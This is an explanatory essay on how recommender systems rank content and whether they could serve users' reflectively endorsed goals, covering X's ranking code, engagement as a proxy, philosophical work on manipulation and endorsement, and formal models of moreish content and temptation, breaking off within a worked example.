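# Using recommender-system targeting for people's own goals, and how that differs from maximising engagement

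## How a recommender chooses, and what it could aim for

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user based on predictions about that user. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, suggest films on Netflix and products on Amazon, and choose many of the advertisements and news stories that people see online. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can work without a query. It relies on targeting, which means using data about a person to predict their response and using that prediction to choose what to show them.

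Early recommender systems asked people for their opinions. GroupLens, which dates from the mid-1990s, helped readers cope with the large number of posts on Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum. As Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts, it collected ratings that readers entered with a single keystroke and tried to predict which posts each reader would rate highly. Most large platforms now learn mainly from what people do, because behaviour is far more plentiful than ratings. The rest of this section explains step by step how these systems work, to see whether they could serve something a person wants on reflection, such as learning a language, and what would have to change.

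### From millions of items to one screen

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, which makes it an unusually detailed public example. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release backwards from the user's timeline and found 13 places where live code depended on a model, service, list or setting that the company had left out. Outsiders can therefore follow the outline of the process, but often can't see the exact values X uses.

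A recommender first gathers candidates. No platform has time to score every item it holds while a user waits for a page to load, so a fast, rough step narrows the selection. On X, this step yields about 1,700 posts per visit, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. The version that X (2026) documents finds strangers' posts by converting each user's history and each post into a list of numbers, like coordinates for a point in space. It then retrieves the posts closest to the user. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

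Next, a model predicts how the user would respond to each remaining candidate. X's current model estimates the probability of 15 actions, including liking, replying, sharing, lingering over the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, explains that the model bases each estimate on how similar people reacted to similar posts. The evidence for similarity comes mostly from past behaviour. Users count as similar if they engaged with similar posts, and posts count as similar if similar users engaged with them. With enough records, software can detect that some people like funny videos and others like informative ones, even if nobody has labelled the videos.

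These predictions are weaker than many people assume. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% even on TikTok. The predictions are useful because, over an enormous number of choices, they are right slightly more often than the alternatives.

The third step combines the predictions into one score per item, usually a weighted sum:

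S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. The version Twitter published in 2023 gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights in the 2026 version, so a post likely to provoke them ranks lower. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities and weights differ in kind. The probability of a reply is a forecast that can be right or wrong, whereas the platform has to judge how much a reply is worth. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0, and better forecasts of replies could not have settled whether that was right. The weighted sum is the system's objective, which its designers build it to maximise.

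The software then sorts the items by score and adjusts the order. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that one account does not fill the screen, and finally checks for spam and violent material. Many platforms also add estimates unrelated to the user's reaction, such as how likely an item is to be clickbait or low-quality news. *Recommended Selves* (2026) therefore distinguishes a "core" ranking algorithm, made of engagement predictions, from the "full" one, and quotes an earlier remark that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement". Engagement predictions still largely determine the order.

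Finally, the user reacts, and the reaction becomes training data for later predictions. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records of more than half a million videos. These records cover only what the system chose to show. If a person has never seen a Spanish lesson in their feed, there is no evidence of whether they would have opened one. Platforms partly correct for this by occasionally showing unfamiliar material to see how users react, and TikTok does so more than most.

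### A worked example

Suppose a platform scores items with this formula:

Score = 10 × P(click) + 0.5 × expected minutes + w × P(user later says "worth my time")

A recommender is choosing between a piece of celebrity gossip and a language lesson for the top place. The minutes and the later verdict apply only if the user opens the item. All the figures are invented.

| Item | P(click) | Expected minutes | P("worth my time") | Score with w = 0 | Score with w = 4 |
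|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 0.30 | 4 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Lesson | 0.10 | 6 | 0.70 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

When w is 0, the platform ignores the later verdict. The gossip gets 3.0 points for its likely click and 2.0 for its minutes, while the lesson gets 1.0 and 3.0, so the gossip wins by 5.0 to 4.0. When w is 4, the predicted verdict adds 0.8 points to the gossip and 2.8 to the lesson, so the lesson wins by 6.8 to 5.8. The order flips when w passes 2. Only the weight on the predicted verdict changes, while the user and the forecasts stay the same.

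This remedy may be harder than it looks, because the form of the formula can matter more than the size of the weights. Suppose the designer counts the later verdict only in proportion to how many people open the item, which seems reasonable because people can't learn from a lesson they skip. The last term becomes w × P(click) × P("worth my time"). For each unit of w, the gossip now gains 0.06 and the lesson 0.07, so w would have to exceed 100 for the lesson to rank above the gossip.

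Li and Gao found something similar in a simulation of X's 2023 ranking. They wanted to narrow the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility sources and posts linking to high-credibility ones. Of 2,083 ways of re-weighting the sum, 74.3% widened the gap. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotations narrowed it. The best re-weighting achieved about three-quarters of that reduction, but only by putting all the weight on quotations, which would have produced a very different feed. Their users were simulated and their subject was misinformation, so the numbers do not carry over to lessons, but the difficulty of reaching a goal by re-weighting probably does.

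The third forecast also needs data. Someone has to ask users whether an item was worth their time, then train a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would have said. Some platforms already use survey answers this way.

### Engagement as a proxy

Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, shares, watch time and return visits. If a man watches a video of a skateboarding dog to the end and sends it to his sister, the platform records a completed view and a share, but not whether he was glad he watched it. Retention, meaning whether a user keeps coming back over weeks or months, is also recorded behaviour, but it takes longer to measure.

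Companies have a practical reason to favour engagement, which is that they can measure it for every post within seconds. They may care about revenue or about keeping users happy, but software can't use either aim directly to decide which of 1,700 posts to put first. A user might enjoy an app for six months and then quit because it has brought no lasting benefit. The platform will have made many changes in that time, and Narayanan notes that it has no good way to tell which ones mattered without a controlled test that runs just as long.

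Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters. People use proxies all the time, as when a tourist who doesn't know a town picks the restaurant with the longest queue and usually eats fairly well.

A proxy becomes less reliable when someone optimises it. If restaurant owners learn that tourists follow queues, they can hire people to stand outside, and the queue stops being a guide to the food. Clicks become a worse guide to quality in much the same way. Across all videos, the ones people click may well be better on average than the ones they skip. But a recommender picks the videos with the highest predicted clicks, and a video can reach that group by being good or by having a misleading thumbnail, which is easier to produce. Choosing the top-scoring videos therefore also favours whatever raises clicks without making a video better. Video makers then notice what gets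 distributed and produce more of it, which further weakens the correlation between clicks and quality.

Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site until the company switched to expected watch time. In 2018, Facebook introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions", saying it wanted to show people more from friends and family and less from brands and media. The score counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The weight on comments stayed high, and Narayanan, who pieced the formula together partly from leaked documents, thinks it quite possible that this fix backfired too, because divisive posts reliably get comments.

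A survey answer of "worth my time" is also a proxy. People may give that answer about a Spanish lesson because they feel they ought to approve of lessons, and remember none of the vocabulary a week later. If someone's goal is to speak Spanish next summer, the answer is probably a better measure of progress than a click, but a platform that optimised heavily for the answer alone would likely end up with lessons that feel worthwhile but teach little.

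### Three meanings of "what the user wants"

Much of the argument over recommenders turns on the word "want", which covers at least three things.

A revealed preference is what an observer infers that a person wants, based on their behaviour. A colleague takes a biscuit at every meeting, so the organiser concludes that she likes biscuits and buys more. A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. A subscriber tells a streaming service that he would like more documentaries, but may keep watching crime dramas. An ideal preference is what a person would like to want or choose, rather than what draws them now. A smoker craves a cigarette after lunch, and would say so if asked, but wishes she did not crave it.

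The smoker shows why asking people is not always enough. Her behaviour matches her honest answer about the present moment, but both conflict with what she would choose for herself. A survey could find this out, but it would have to ask a different question.

### Where the question came from

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, made an early and direct case against relying on behaviour alone. They did not dispute that behaviour predicts behaviour well, but they objected that designers had begun to ignore what users said whenever it disagreed with what users did. Such a mismatch, they argued, has two possible explanations. The person may not understand their own desires, in which case following their behaviour will produce good recommendations. Or the person may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on it will reinforce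 what they want to escape, though the clicks can look identical in both cases.

Ekstrand and Willemsen took an example from Neil Hunt of Netflix, who had observed in a 2014 talk that the company's key metric, users watching films, did not distinguish people who got value from the service from people addicted to it. They wanted recommenders that help people become their "better selves". One of their practical models was an energy-saving system that ranked household measures by difficulty, from switching off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine, so that it could suggest a step within each person's reach. They also asked for reciprocity, the give-and-take of a real conversation, an idea they borrowed from Ursula Franklin, a writer on technology. Without it, users can only take or leave what a system gives them.

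Three years later, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) brought the problem to people who worry about advanced AI. In that field, alignment means getting AI systems to act according to the intentions and values of the people they serve. Vendrov and Nixon proposed that recommenders should aim more at a user's "extrapolated volition", which is what the user would want with more information and more time to deliberate. In one of their examples, a user tells the system in ordinary language about a long-term goal, such as getting fit or getting into college, and the system shifts its recommendations slightly to make success more likely. A long-term goal here is an outcome that the person endorses on reflection and that takes weeks or more to reach. In another example, the user sees a monthly summary of where their time went and sets the mix they would prefer.

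Their post opened with strong claims about addiction and radicalisation. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative", and that their main argument did not strongly depend on it. That seems right, because a system can fall short of what it could do for people without injuring them. They also saw a danger in their own proposal. Software able to optimise for people's long-term goals would be deeply involved in their lives, and a company could use the same ability to make more addictive products.

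Both authors then joined a larger group to write *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), which collected cases of real recommenders that had been changed in this way. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) argued that if recommenders should not optimise for engagement, they need another objective, because a list of things to avoid does not determine what the software should select. Critics often leave that objective unspecified.

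A recommender could aim for goal-aligned personalisation, where the objective is progress towards a goal the user has set or endorsed. It is less clear what this would require. The question has two forms, and philosophers disagree about both.

A recommender might need only a new term in its score to serve people's own goals. The platform would keep its candidates, forecasts and weighted sum, but replace "worth my time" with the best available measure of progress in Spanish and set its weight, w, high enough to matter. On this view, the engineering is hard, but the basic design stays the same.

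Perhaps the recommender needs a different relation to the user. Someone learning Spanish would choose that goal herself, see how the system had interpreted it, correct it when it was wrong and drop the goal when her plans changed. A platform could add a new term to its objective without allowing her any of this. It could infer from her records that she is the kind of person who would be glad to have learned Spanish, and steer her towards it without ever asking.

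## Arguments over whether serving goals differs in kind from seeking clicks

Suppose two apps make the same forecasts and put the same Spanish lesson at the top of a woman's screen. She told the first app that she wanted to speak Spanish by the summer, while the second inferred that goal from her records without asking her. Whether this difference matters depends on what makes a goal hers, and on whether a company can wrong her by how it moves her towards a goal she does have.

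### If only the objective differs

On the simplest view, a recommender is neutral, and whether it serves people's goals or seeks clicks depends entirely on its objective. The same kind of satnav can direct a driver to a hospital or a casino, and it computes both routes in the same way. Likewise, changing a single weight was enough to rank the language lesson above the celebrity gossip.

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives this view some support. She traces the harms that people attribute to social media, including polarisation and poor mental health, to a mismatch between the predictable behaviour that the algorithms optimise and the human goals their predictions should serve. The systems work as their designers intended. If this mismatch were the only cause of the harms, a better objective would fix them.

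Lerman does not call the machinery neutral, however, and her account of how the mismatch arises is the best objection to the idea that it is. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic responses from slow, deliberate ones. The fast ones are more frequent and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict, so a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly about automatic reactions. Those reactions then feed back into its training data. Such feedback can mislead even without personalisation. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman cites, participants rated songs by unknown artists, and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. Songs that led early pulled further ahead, different songs became the most popular under identical conditions, and a song's quality, as judged by a control group, was a poor predictor of its popularity.

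A language-learning company could therefore set its objective to "words remembered next month" and still have thousands of records of which notifications make a user open the app tonight, but very few of what she remembered. Its software would tend to favour whatever it could predict. Someone who considers the technology neutral can reply that this is only a shortage of data, and Lerman herself recommends surveys and other ways of asking people for their considered preferences. That is a fair reply, but it means the signals have to change along with the objective. How much of the skew would remain with better signals is an open question, since Lerman offers a framework and a research agenda but no measurement.

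### What endorsement adds

A friend who takes away a smoker's cigarettes does her a favour if she asked him to, but he is interfering if she didn't, even if her lungs benefit equally. People who see a difference in kind between the two Spanish apps think the woman's request likewise gives the first app an authority that the second lacks.

This argument needs a distinction that Frankfurt (1971) drew in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. Frankfurt cared most about second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Some second-order desires are not volitions, as when a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, but never wants to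 act on it.

Frankfurt then compared three addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates his addiction and always fights it, without success. Another has never considered whether he wants the craving to move him, though he may plan cleverly to get the drug. Frankfurt called such an agent a "wanton", and thought animals and very young children were wantons too. The third is delighted with his addiction and would restore the craving if it faded. Records of their doses would look the same. A recommender that learns only from behaviour likewise cannot distinguish users who want to be moved by their desires from those who don't, so in effect it treats every user as a wanton.

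The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein built a practical test on a similar idea in *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as a way of presenting choices that predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. In their standard example, a cafeteria puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. They wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that this phrase recurs throughout the book. The first Spanish app can use the woman's own request, while the second has to rely on a guess about her judgement.

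Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, questioned why a second-order desire should have any special authority, since it is simply another desire and adding it to an inner conflict only increases the number of competing desires. A person could be as indifferent to which of her second-order desires wins as the wanton is to which of his cravings wins. Frankfurt had seen that this might lead to an endless series of higher desires, and answered that a decisive commitment ends the series. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that the authority comes from the commitment rather than from the ranking of desires.

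Watson preferred to separate desiring from valuing. He took a person's values to be the aims and principles that she would, when calm and not deceiving herself, say make for a good and defensible life. He also thought that people usually start by asking which course of action is worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires should win. That suggests a designer would do better to ask people "What would you like to be able to do by the summer?" than to ask about their urges. But the answers may not reflect what people value. Watson described someone whose upbringing left her with an aversion to divorce that persists although she sees no justification for staying married. A wish to learn Spanish could also be left over from someone's upbringing, and she could feel guilty about skipping lessons even if she doesn't value learning the language.

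Endorsement can also result from manipulation. Frankfurt allowed that another person might deliberately turn someone into the contented addict, and that the addict might still be fully responsible for taking the drug. A platform could similarly lead a user to approve of whatever it shows her. Her approval would be sincere, but it would be a poor defence of the platform because the platform had produced it.

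### Steering people without their knowledge

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that covert steering harms people even when it leads them towards a goal they chose freely. They imagine a woman who loves martinis and plans an evening of drinking, though she agrees it is a bad idea. Her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they share articles online about the calories in alcohol, expecting her to see them. She reads the articles and decides not to drink. On this account, her friends have manipulated her, although she did what she thought best. If they had openly paraded martinis in front of her, they would have pushed her towards the worse choice, but this would not have been manipulation because she could have seen what they were doing and resisted it.

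Susser and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately hidden influence on another person's decision. It differs from persuasion, which gives someone reasons or incentives she can assess, and from coercion, which leaves her only one acceptable option, because in both of those cases she knows she is being influenced. Online manipulation usually also exploits a weakness and targets an individual. Their clearest case is a leaked Facebook document, reported in 2017, about identifying moments when teenagers felt "worthless" so that advertisers could reach them. Facebook denied offering such targeting.

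In the article, only concealment is necessary for manipulation, and targeting makes it worse. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion paper by the same three authors, also includes the targeting and exploitation of weaknesses in its definition. Learning software that secretly steered someone towards harder lessons, without exploiting any weakness, would count as manipulative if concealment is enough, but not if exploitation is also required.

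Susser and colleagues argue that the harm is losing authorship over one's decisions, so a person can suffer it even if she would have chosen the same thing anyway. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the pictures for his own walls even though an art expert might choose better ones.

In *‘Hypernudge’* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung explains why software makes this more serious. She contrasts a speed hump, which slows ambulances along with everyone else, with Google Maps, which tracks each car and the traffic around it, and recalculates from the car's new position if the driver ignores a suggestion. Yeung calls this kind of personal, continually updated nudge a hypernudge. It adjusts to the individual's behaviour, sends data back to the designer for other uses, and responds to trends across all its users. A single change by a company such as Facebook can affect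 millions of people at once.

In Yeung's Google Maps example, drivers choose their own destination, can see the route, and can leave it whenever they like. One of the most familiar hypernudges therefore already serves a goal the user has set, which suggests that the mechanism alone doesn't make a hypernudge objectionable. Yeung's larger worry is that companies use the mechanism for their own advantage, in ways users can't inspect.

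Yeung considers whether disclosure can stop a nudge from being manipulative. She imagines a cafeteria with a sign explaining that the healthier food is at the front because many customers want to eat well and find it hard. She accepts that the sign may remove the manipulation, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere, though it would probably also weaken the nudge. Online notices have further problems. Yeung cites an estimate by McDonald and Cranor that a person would need 244 hours a year to read every privacy policy they encounter. A notice short enough to read leaves out details that people need, and people who agree to let a company collect their data have not agreed to let it deceive them.

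Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is too hard to define. When a government puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues reply that people only need their ordinary assumptions to be reliable. A smoker can guess roughly who put the picture there and why. If she learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to require the warnings so that smokers would switch to drinking, she could rightly feel manipulated. By this standard, a teacher who picks the next exercise without explaining her choice does nothing wrong, because her pupils correctly assume she picked it to teach them something, but it is less clear what people assume about a recommender.

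### Whether there is a true preference to find

Talk of serving what someone "really" wants may assume too much. Infante and colleagues criticise what economists call preference purification, which treats a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what she would have preferred without them. Thaler and Sunstein, for example, appeal to the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how such an agent would think.

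They use an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler to show how hard it is to tell which choices are mistakes. Some students received a coffee mug and could sell it back, while others chose between a mug and a sum of money. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. The gap seems irrational, but it doesn't show which value is mistaken. In another study, Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to pick a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who picked in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, chose more unhealthy snacks, such as Mars bars, than those who picked after lunch. The time of day is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but it doesn't follow that workers who picked a Mars bar made a mistake and truly wanted an apple.

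The same problem arises when a subscriber plans documentaries on Sunday and watches crime dramas on Tuesday. Treating Sunday's plan as the real preference needs an argument, and Tuesday's behaviour at least shows what he chose when both were available. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, as when a household overpays for identical electricity. Price ranks those options independently of anyone's perceptions, but no similar measure ranks apples against Mars bars or documentaries against dramas.

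They also consider a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent is overriding a real desire for a real pleasure, and doesn't have to pretend that the child has made a mistake. When a planner calls an adult's choices mistakes, overruling them looks more like help. A company can make overruling someone's viewing choices look more like help in the same way, by describing them as a lapse from her "true" preferences.

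Defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together, and bases purification on the latter. This avoids the odd psychology of an inner agent, but coherence may not settle which preference should count, since the subscriber could become coherent either by watching documentaries or by admitting that he doesn't want them. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes a similar choice. To get from behaviour to the preferences that should count, economists rely either on the principle that those preferences do not vary with context or on the principle that the consumer is sovereign.

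A simpler reply is that the woman learning Spanish asked for help, so nobody has to reconstruct her preference. The critique therefore applies most strongly to the app that inferred her goal. It also applies somewhat to the other app, because an answer in January is also a choice made in a particular context. Infante and colleagues note that when people judge their satisfaction with life, they give extra weight to whatever they are thinking about. Asking people about their long-term goals may therefore lead them to give those goals extra weight.

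### Goals that change as people pursue them

An honestly stated goal may change. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes people whose values are rich and hard to put into words. They enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, typically a number, and the number comes to dominate their reasoning. For example, someone takes up exercise for her health, buys a step counter and ends up caring mainly about steps. On a language app, the number might be a streak, the count of consecutive days on which she has done a lesson. She may repeat an easy exercise at midnight to protect her streak, and would sincerely say that she wants to keep it going, because a proxy from the company's software has become her own aim.

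A simple measure such as a step count may motivate a person to be active when the broader goal of health never did. But once she pursues the count instead of her health, her endorsement of the app is weak evidence that it still serves her original goal. It would help to ask her about that goal directly, and to ask again after she has taken a break from the app.

A different problem is that people sometimes pursue values they can't yet fully understand, as Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018). A student might take a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love classical music. She can't yet hear everything worth loving in it, and she knows her present reasons are incomplete. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value the person has only partly grasped. Learning Spanish to read its poetry is similar. A recommender that served only what the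 learner could already appreciate might never show her a difficult poem.

Callard's argument offers some reassurance to people who accept the critique of purification, since it means a learner can have a goal without already having a hidden, fully formed preference. Companies can easily abuse the argument, because almost any company can claim that its users will thank it later. But Callard's learner is working towards the new value herself, unlike someone whose values a company is quietly changing.

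### Five criteria and three cases

These arguments suggest five things to check. The first is whether the user endorses the goal, and how she came to endorse it. The second is whether the company is open about its method, at least enough for her ordinary assumptions to be reliable. The third is whether the system lets people stop when they succeed, as Google Maps ends its guidance when the driver arrives. The fourth is how easily people can leave, as Yeung's cafeteria customers could by eating elsewhere. The fifth is who gains, and especially whether the company would still gain if the user failed.

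The table applies the criteria to typical versions of three products, though actual products vary.

| | Language app's reminder | Video site's autoplay | Child's reading app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Clear if the learner set the goal and the time | Often just a default setting | From the parent; the child may not have a view |
| Openness | Purpose is obvious; the choice of wording may not be | Next video is visible; the reason for it is not | Parent may understand it; child probably doesn't |
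| Success lets the user stop | If the course has an end | No natural end | If the child moves on to ordinary books |
| Ease of leaving | Easy, though a long streak adds a cost | Easy each time, but the viewer must act | Easy for the parent, not for the child |
| Who gains | Learner and company, perhaps for different reasons | Company if it sells advertising; viewer sometimes | Child if it teaches; company if the parent keeps paying |

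A reminder to practise Spanish is easier to defend if the learner chose to receive it at eight o'clock and can switch it off. It is harder to defend if the company's software has detected that she is most likely to comply when she feels guilty, and sends a reproachful message at those times. Her goal is the same, and she may even learn more Spanish, but the company is exploiting a weakness that she probably doesn't know it has found.

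Autoplay shows why being open about a design is not enough to justify it. Susser and colleagues compare Uber's practice of lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ends to Netflix's automatic queues, and say that Uber's practice may not be manipulative. Yeung observes that liberal political theory offers few grounds for objecting to designs that keep people logged in if the company discloses them and users consent. The stronger objection is that autoplay continues until viewers act, on a site that may earn more the longer they stay. Even so, someone who wants cartoons on in the background while ironing may fully endorse it.

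With the reading app, "as judged by themselves" gives little guidance, because a small child can't yet judge. The parent has authority similar to that of the parent with the chocolate, and openly overrides what the child wants. That authority should shrink as the child grows. In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson described treating young children as a compromise that keeps shifting towards how people treat adults. An app chosen for a four-year-old might therefore let her pick the books at seven and see her own progress at ten.

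Evidence can settle some of these arguments. Researchers can time how long it takes to cancel a subscription, and check whether people who reach their goal use the app less. They can ask users how they think the system chooses, then compare the answers with what it does. Company accounts show who earns what, and randomised trials, which assign people to conditions by chance, can show whether a system helps people learn. Evidence can only partly settle questions about endorsement, because surveys can show what people approve of and whether their approval lasts, but not whether a plan someone made on Sunday should count for more than a choice they make on Tuesday.

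Evidence also cannot decide how much concealment matters, because people can accept the same findings and still disagree about it. Suppose a trial found that covert reminders taught people more Spanish than open ones. Someone who cared only about results would choose the covert reminders. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation may sometimes be justified, for example to save a kidnapping victim, but they would still count the learners' lost authorship of their choices as a harm to weigh against the extra vocabulary.

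## Formal models of what clicks conceal

A company that sincerely wants to give people what they would choose on reflection still has to work out what that is, mostly from records of clicks and time spent. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of this problem. A model can show what would follow if people behaved in a certain way, and it can show that a common-sense inference doesn't hold. It can't show that people do behave that way, so its conclusions depend heavily on what it assumes about users.

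### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest wants more and refills the bowl. The guest finishes that too, and goes home wishing he had eaten less. Like the host, the platform in the paper's model aims to benefit its users. It gives no weight to profit, but it can observe how long people stay and not how much good the platform does them.

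The user in the model has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which plans ahead. Only benefit to the reflective self counts as benefit to the user. She consumes one item after another, as in a feed, and four quantities determine how her session goes:

- **Value (v̄)** is the average benefit of an item while she is still interested.
- **The outside option (W)** is the benefit she would get from doing something else for the same time.
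- **Span (q)** is the chance, after each item, that she is still interested. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.
- **Moreishness (p)** is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive self, so that she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

A session has two parts. While she is interested, she consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to hook her. This second part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the two parts gives:

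Benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected benefit is negative, she stays away and both totals are zero.

Moreishness reduces the benefit in the first formula and lengthens the session in the second. The figures in the table are invented. W is 1, v̄ is 2 and q is 0.8, so she always wants five items.

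| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Total items | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | She stays away | 0 | 0 |

If a platform tested gradually more moreish material, sessions would double in length and each test would look like a success until users abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. They connect this to people who announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

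Now suppose the platform improves its material instead, raising q to 0.875 and keeping p at zero. The user wants eight items, consumes eight, and gets a benefit of 8, whereas the eight-item session in the table gave her a benefit of 2. The platform can't distinguish these two cases from session length alone. A browser extension that re-ranked the feed using only her activity would face the same problem, even if it were independent of the platform and meant to help her.

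Real changes usually alter several quantities at once, because moreish material is often more enjoyable too. Suppose that in the same example v̄ rises by 0.8 for each unit of p. The benefit now rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from zero to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and the session lasts nearly 14 items. A language course might gain from some jokes and cliffhangers in this way. Raising engagement would help users up to a point, but the company could not tell from its session data when it had passed that point.

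### When engagement is a good guide

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the material with the longest sessions can be less beneficial than the best material for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span but a lower value, which happens when people take longer to get what they came for. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do.

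Padding of this sort can increase engagement even when the learner has full control of her behaviour. Suppose a short course on the Spanish past tense holds her interest for two lessons, each worth 5 to her, while a padded version holds it for five lessons worth 2 each. If W is 1, the short course gives her a benefit of 8 and the padded one a benefit of 5, but a company that maximised engagement would choose the padded course. This may be a bigger risk for educational products than moreishness is, since many completed lessons look like progress to both the learner and the company.

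Maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no material is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. More precisely, suppose p never exceeds α and every v̄ lies within β of some typical value v₀. Then the benefit lost by choosing the material with the longest sessions is at most:

2β × (length of the most beneficial session) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

If α is 0.1, β is 0.05, v₀ is 2 and the most beneficial session lasts five items, the loss is at most 0.73, out of a possible benefit of about 5. Under these conditions sessions differ mainly in span, so the longer ones are mostly the ones people wanted. If α rises to 0.5, the upper bound on the loss rises to 2.55, about half the possible benefit. In a poster on the same work, Kleinberg and colleagues write that the most-viewed calculus tutorial might just be the best one, whereas clickbait can get many views and have little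 value.

A platform can't observe p, q or v̄, but it can look for signs of them. If it inserts a suggested break into the feed, people who are still interested will probably carry on, while people who are only hooked get a chance to leave, so a sharp fall in time spent suggests moreish material. If viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos when the platform turns on autoplay, the gossip is probably more moreish. The platform can also count how many people visit, since longer sessions among fewer visitors are a bad sign. Surveys produce too little data to rank everything, but they can show for which kinds of material engagement is a reliable signal. Kleinberg and colleagues caution against simply minimising the time people regret, because a platform could achieve that if nobody opened the app.

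All of these checks depend on a designer's judgement about what a break or autoplay does to people. The model is also static, in that the user's tastes stay the same and using the app today creates no habit that affects her tomorrow.

### Enrichment and temptation

The user in this model decides only whether to carry on, while someone opening Netflix also has to decide what to watch. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) model that choice in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's old DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. That author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do. Recommending the film, however good it was, achieved nothing while easier options were available.

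Each item in their model has an enrichment, u, which is whatever the user genuinely wants to get from it, and a temptation, v, which is its immediate pull. (The letter v had a different meaning in the previous model.) Both vary from person to person. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

Choice score = λu + (1 − λ)v

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much enrichment counts when the user chooses. She can always choose something off the platform. This outside option has its own enrichment and temptation, and it changes from one occasion to the next.

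The recommender's objective is consumed enrichment, which is the expected total of u over everything the user ends up choosing, including things off the platform:

Maximise E[u(i₁) + u(i₂) + … + u(i_T)]

Here i₁ is the option she chooses in the first round, and so on up to round T. This differs from adding up the enrichment of the platform's recommendations, because she may ignore them.

Suppose λ is 0.3 and the platform has three items to offer. The last two rows show things she might do instead. These figures are also invented.

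| Option | Enrichment (u) | Temptation (v) | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Explainer | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Gossip | 1 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Another app | 2 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Studying | 8 | 3 | 4.5 |

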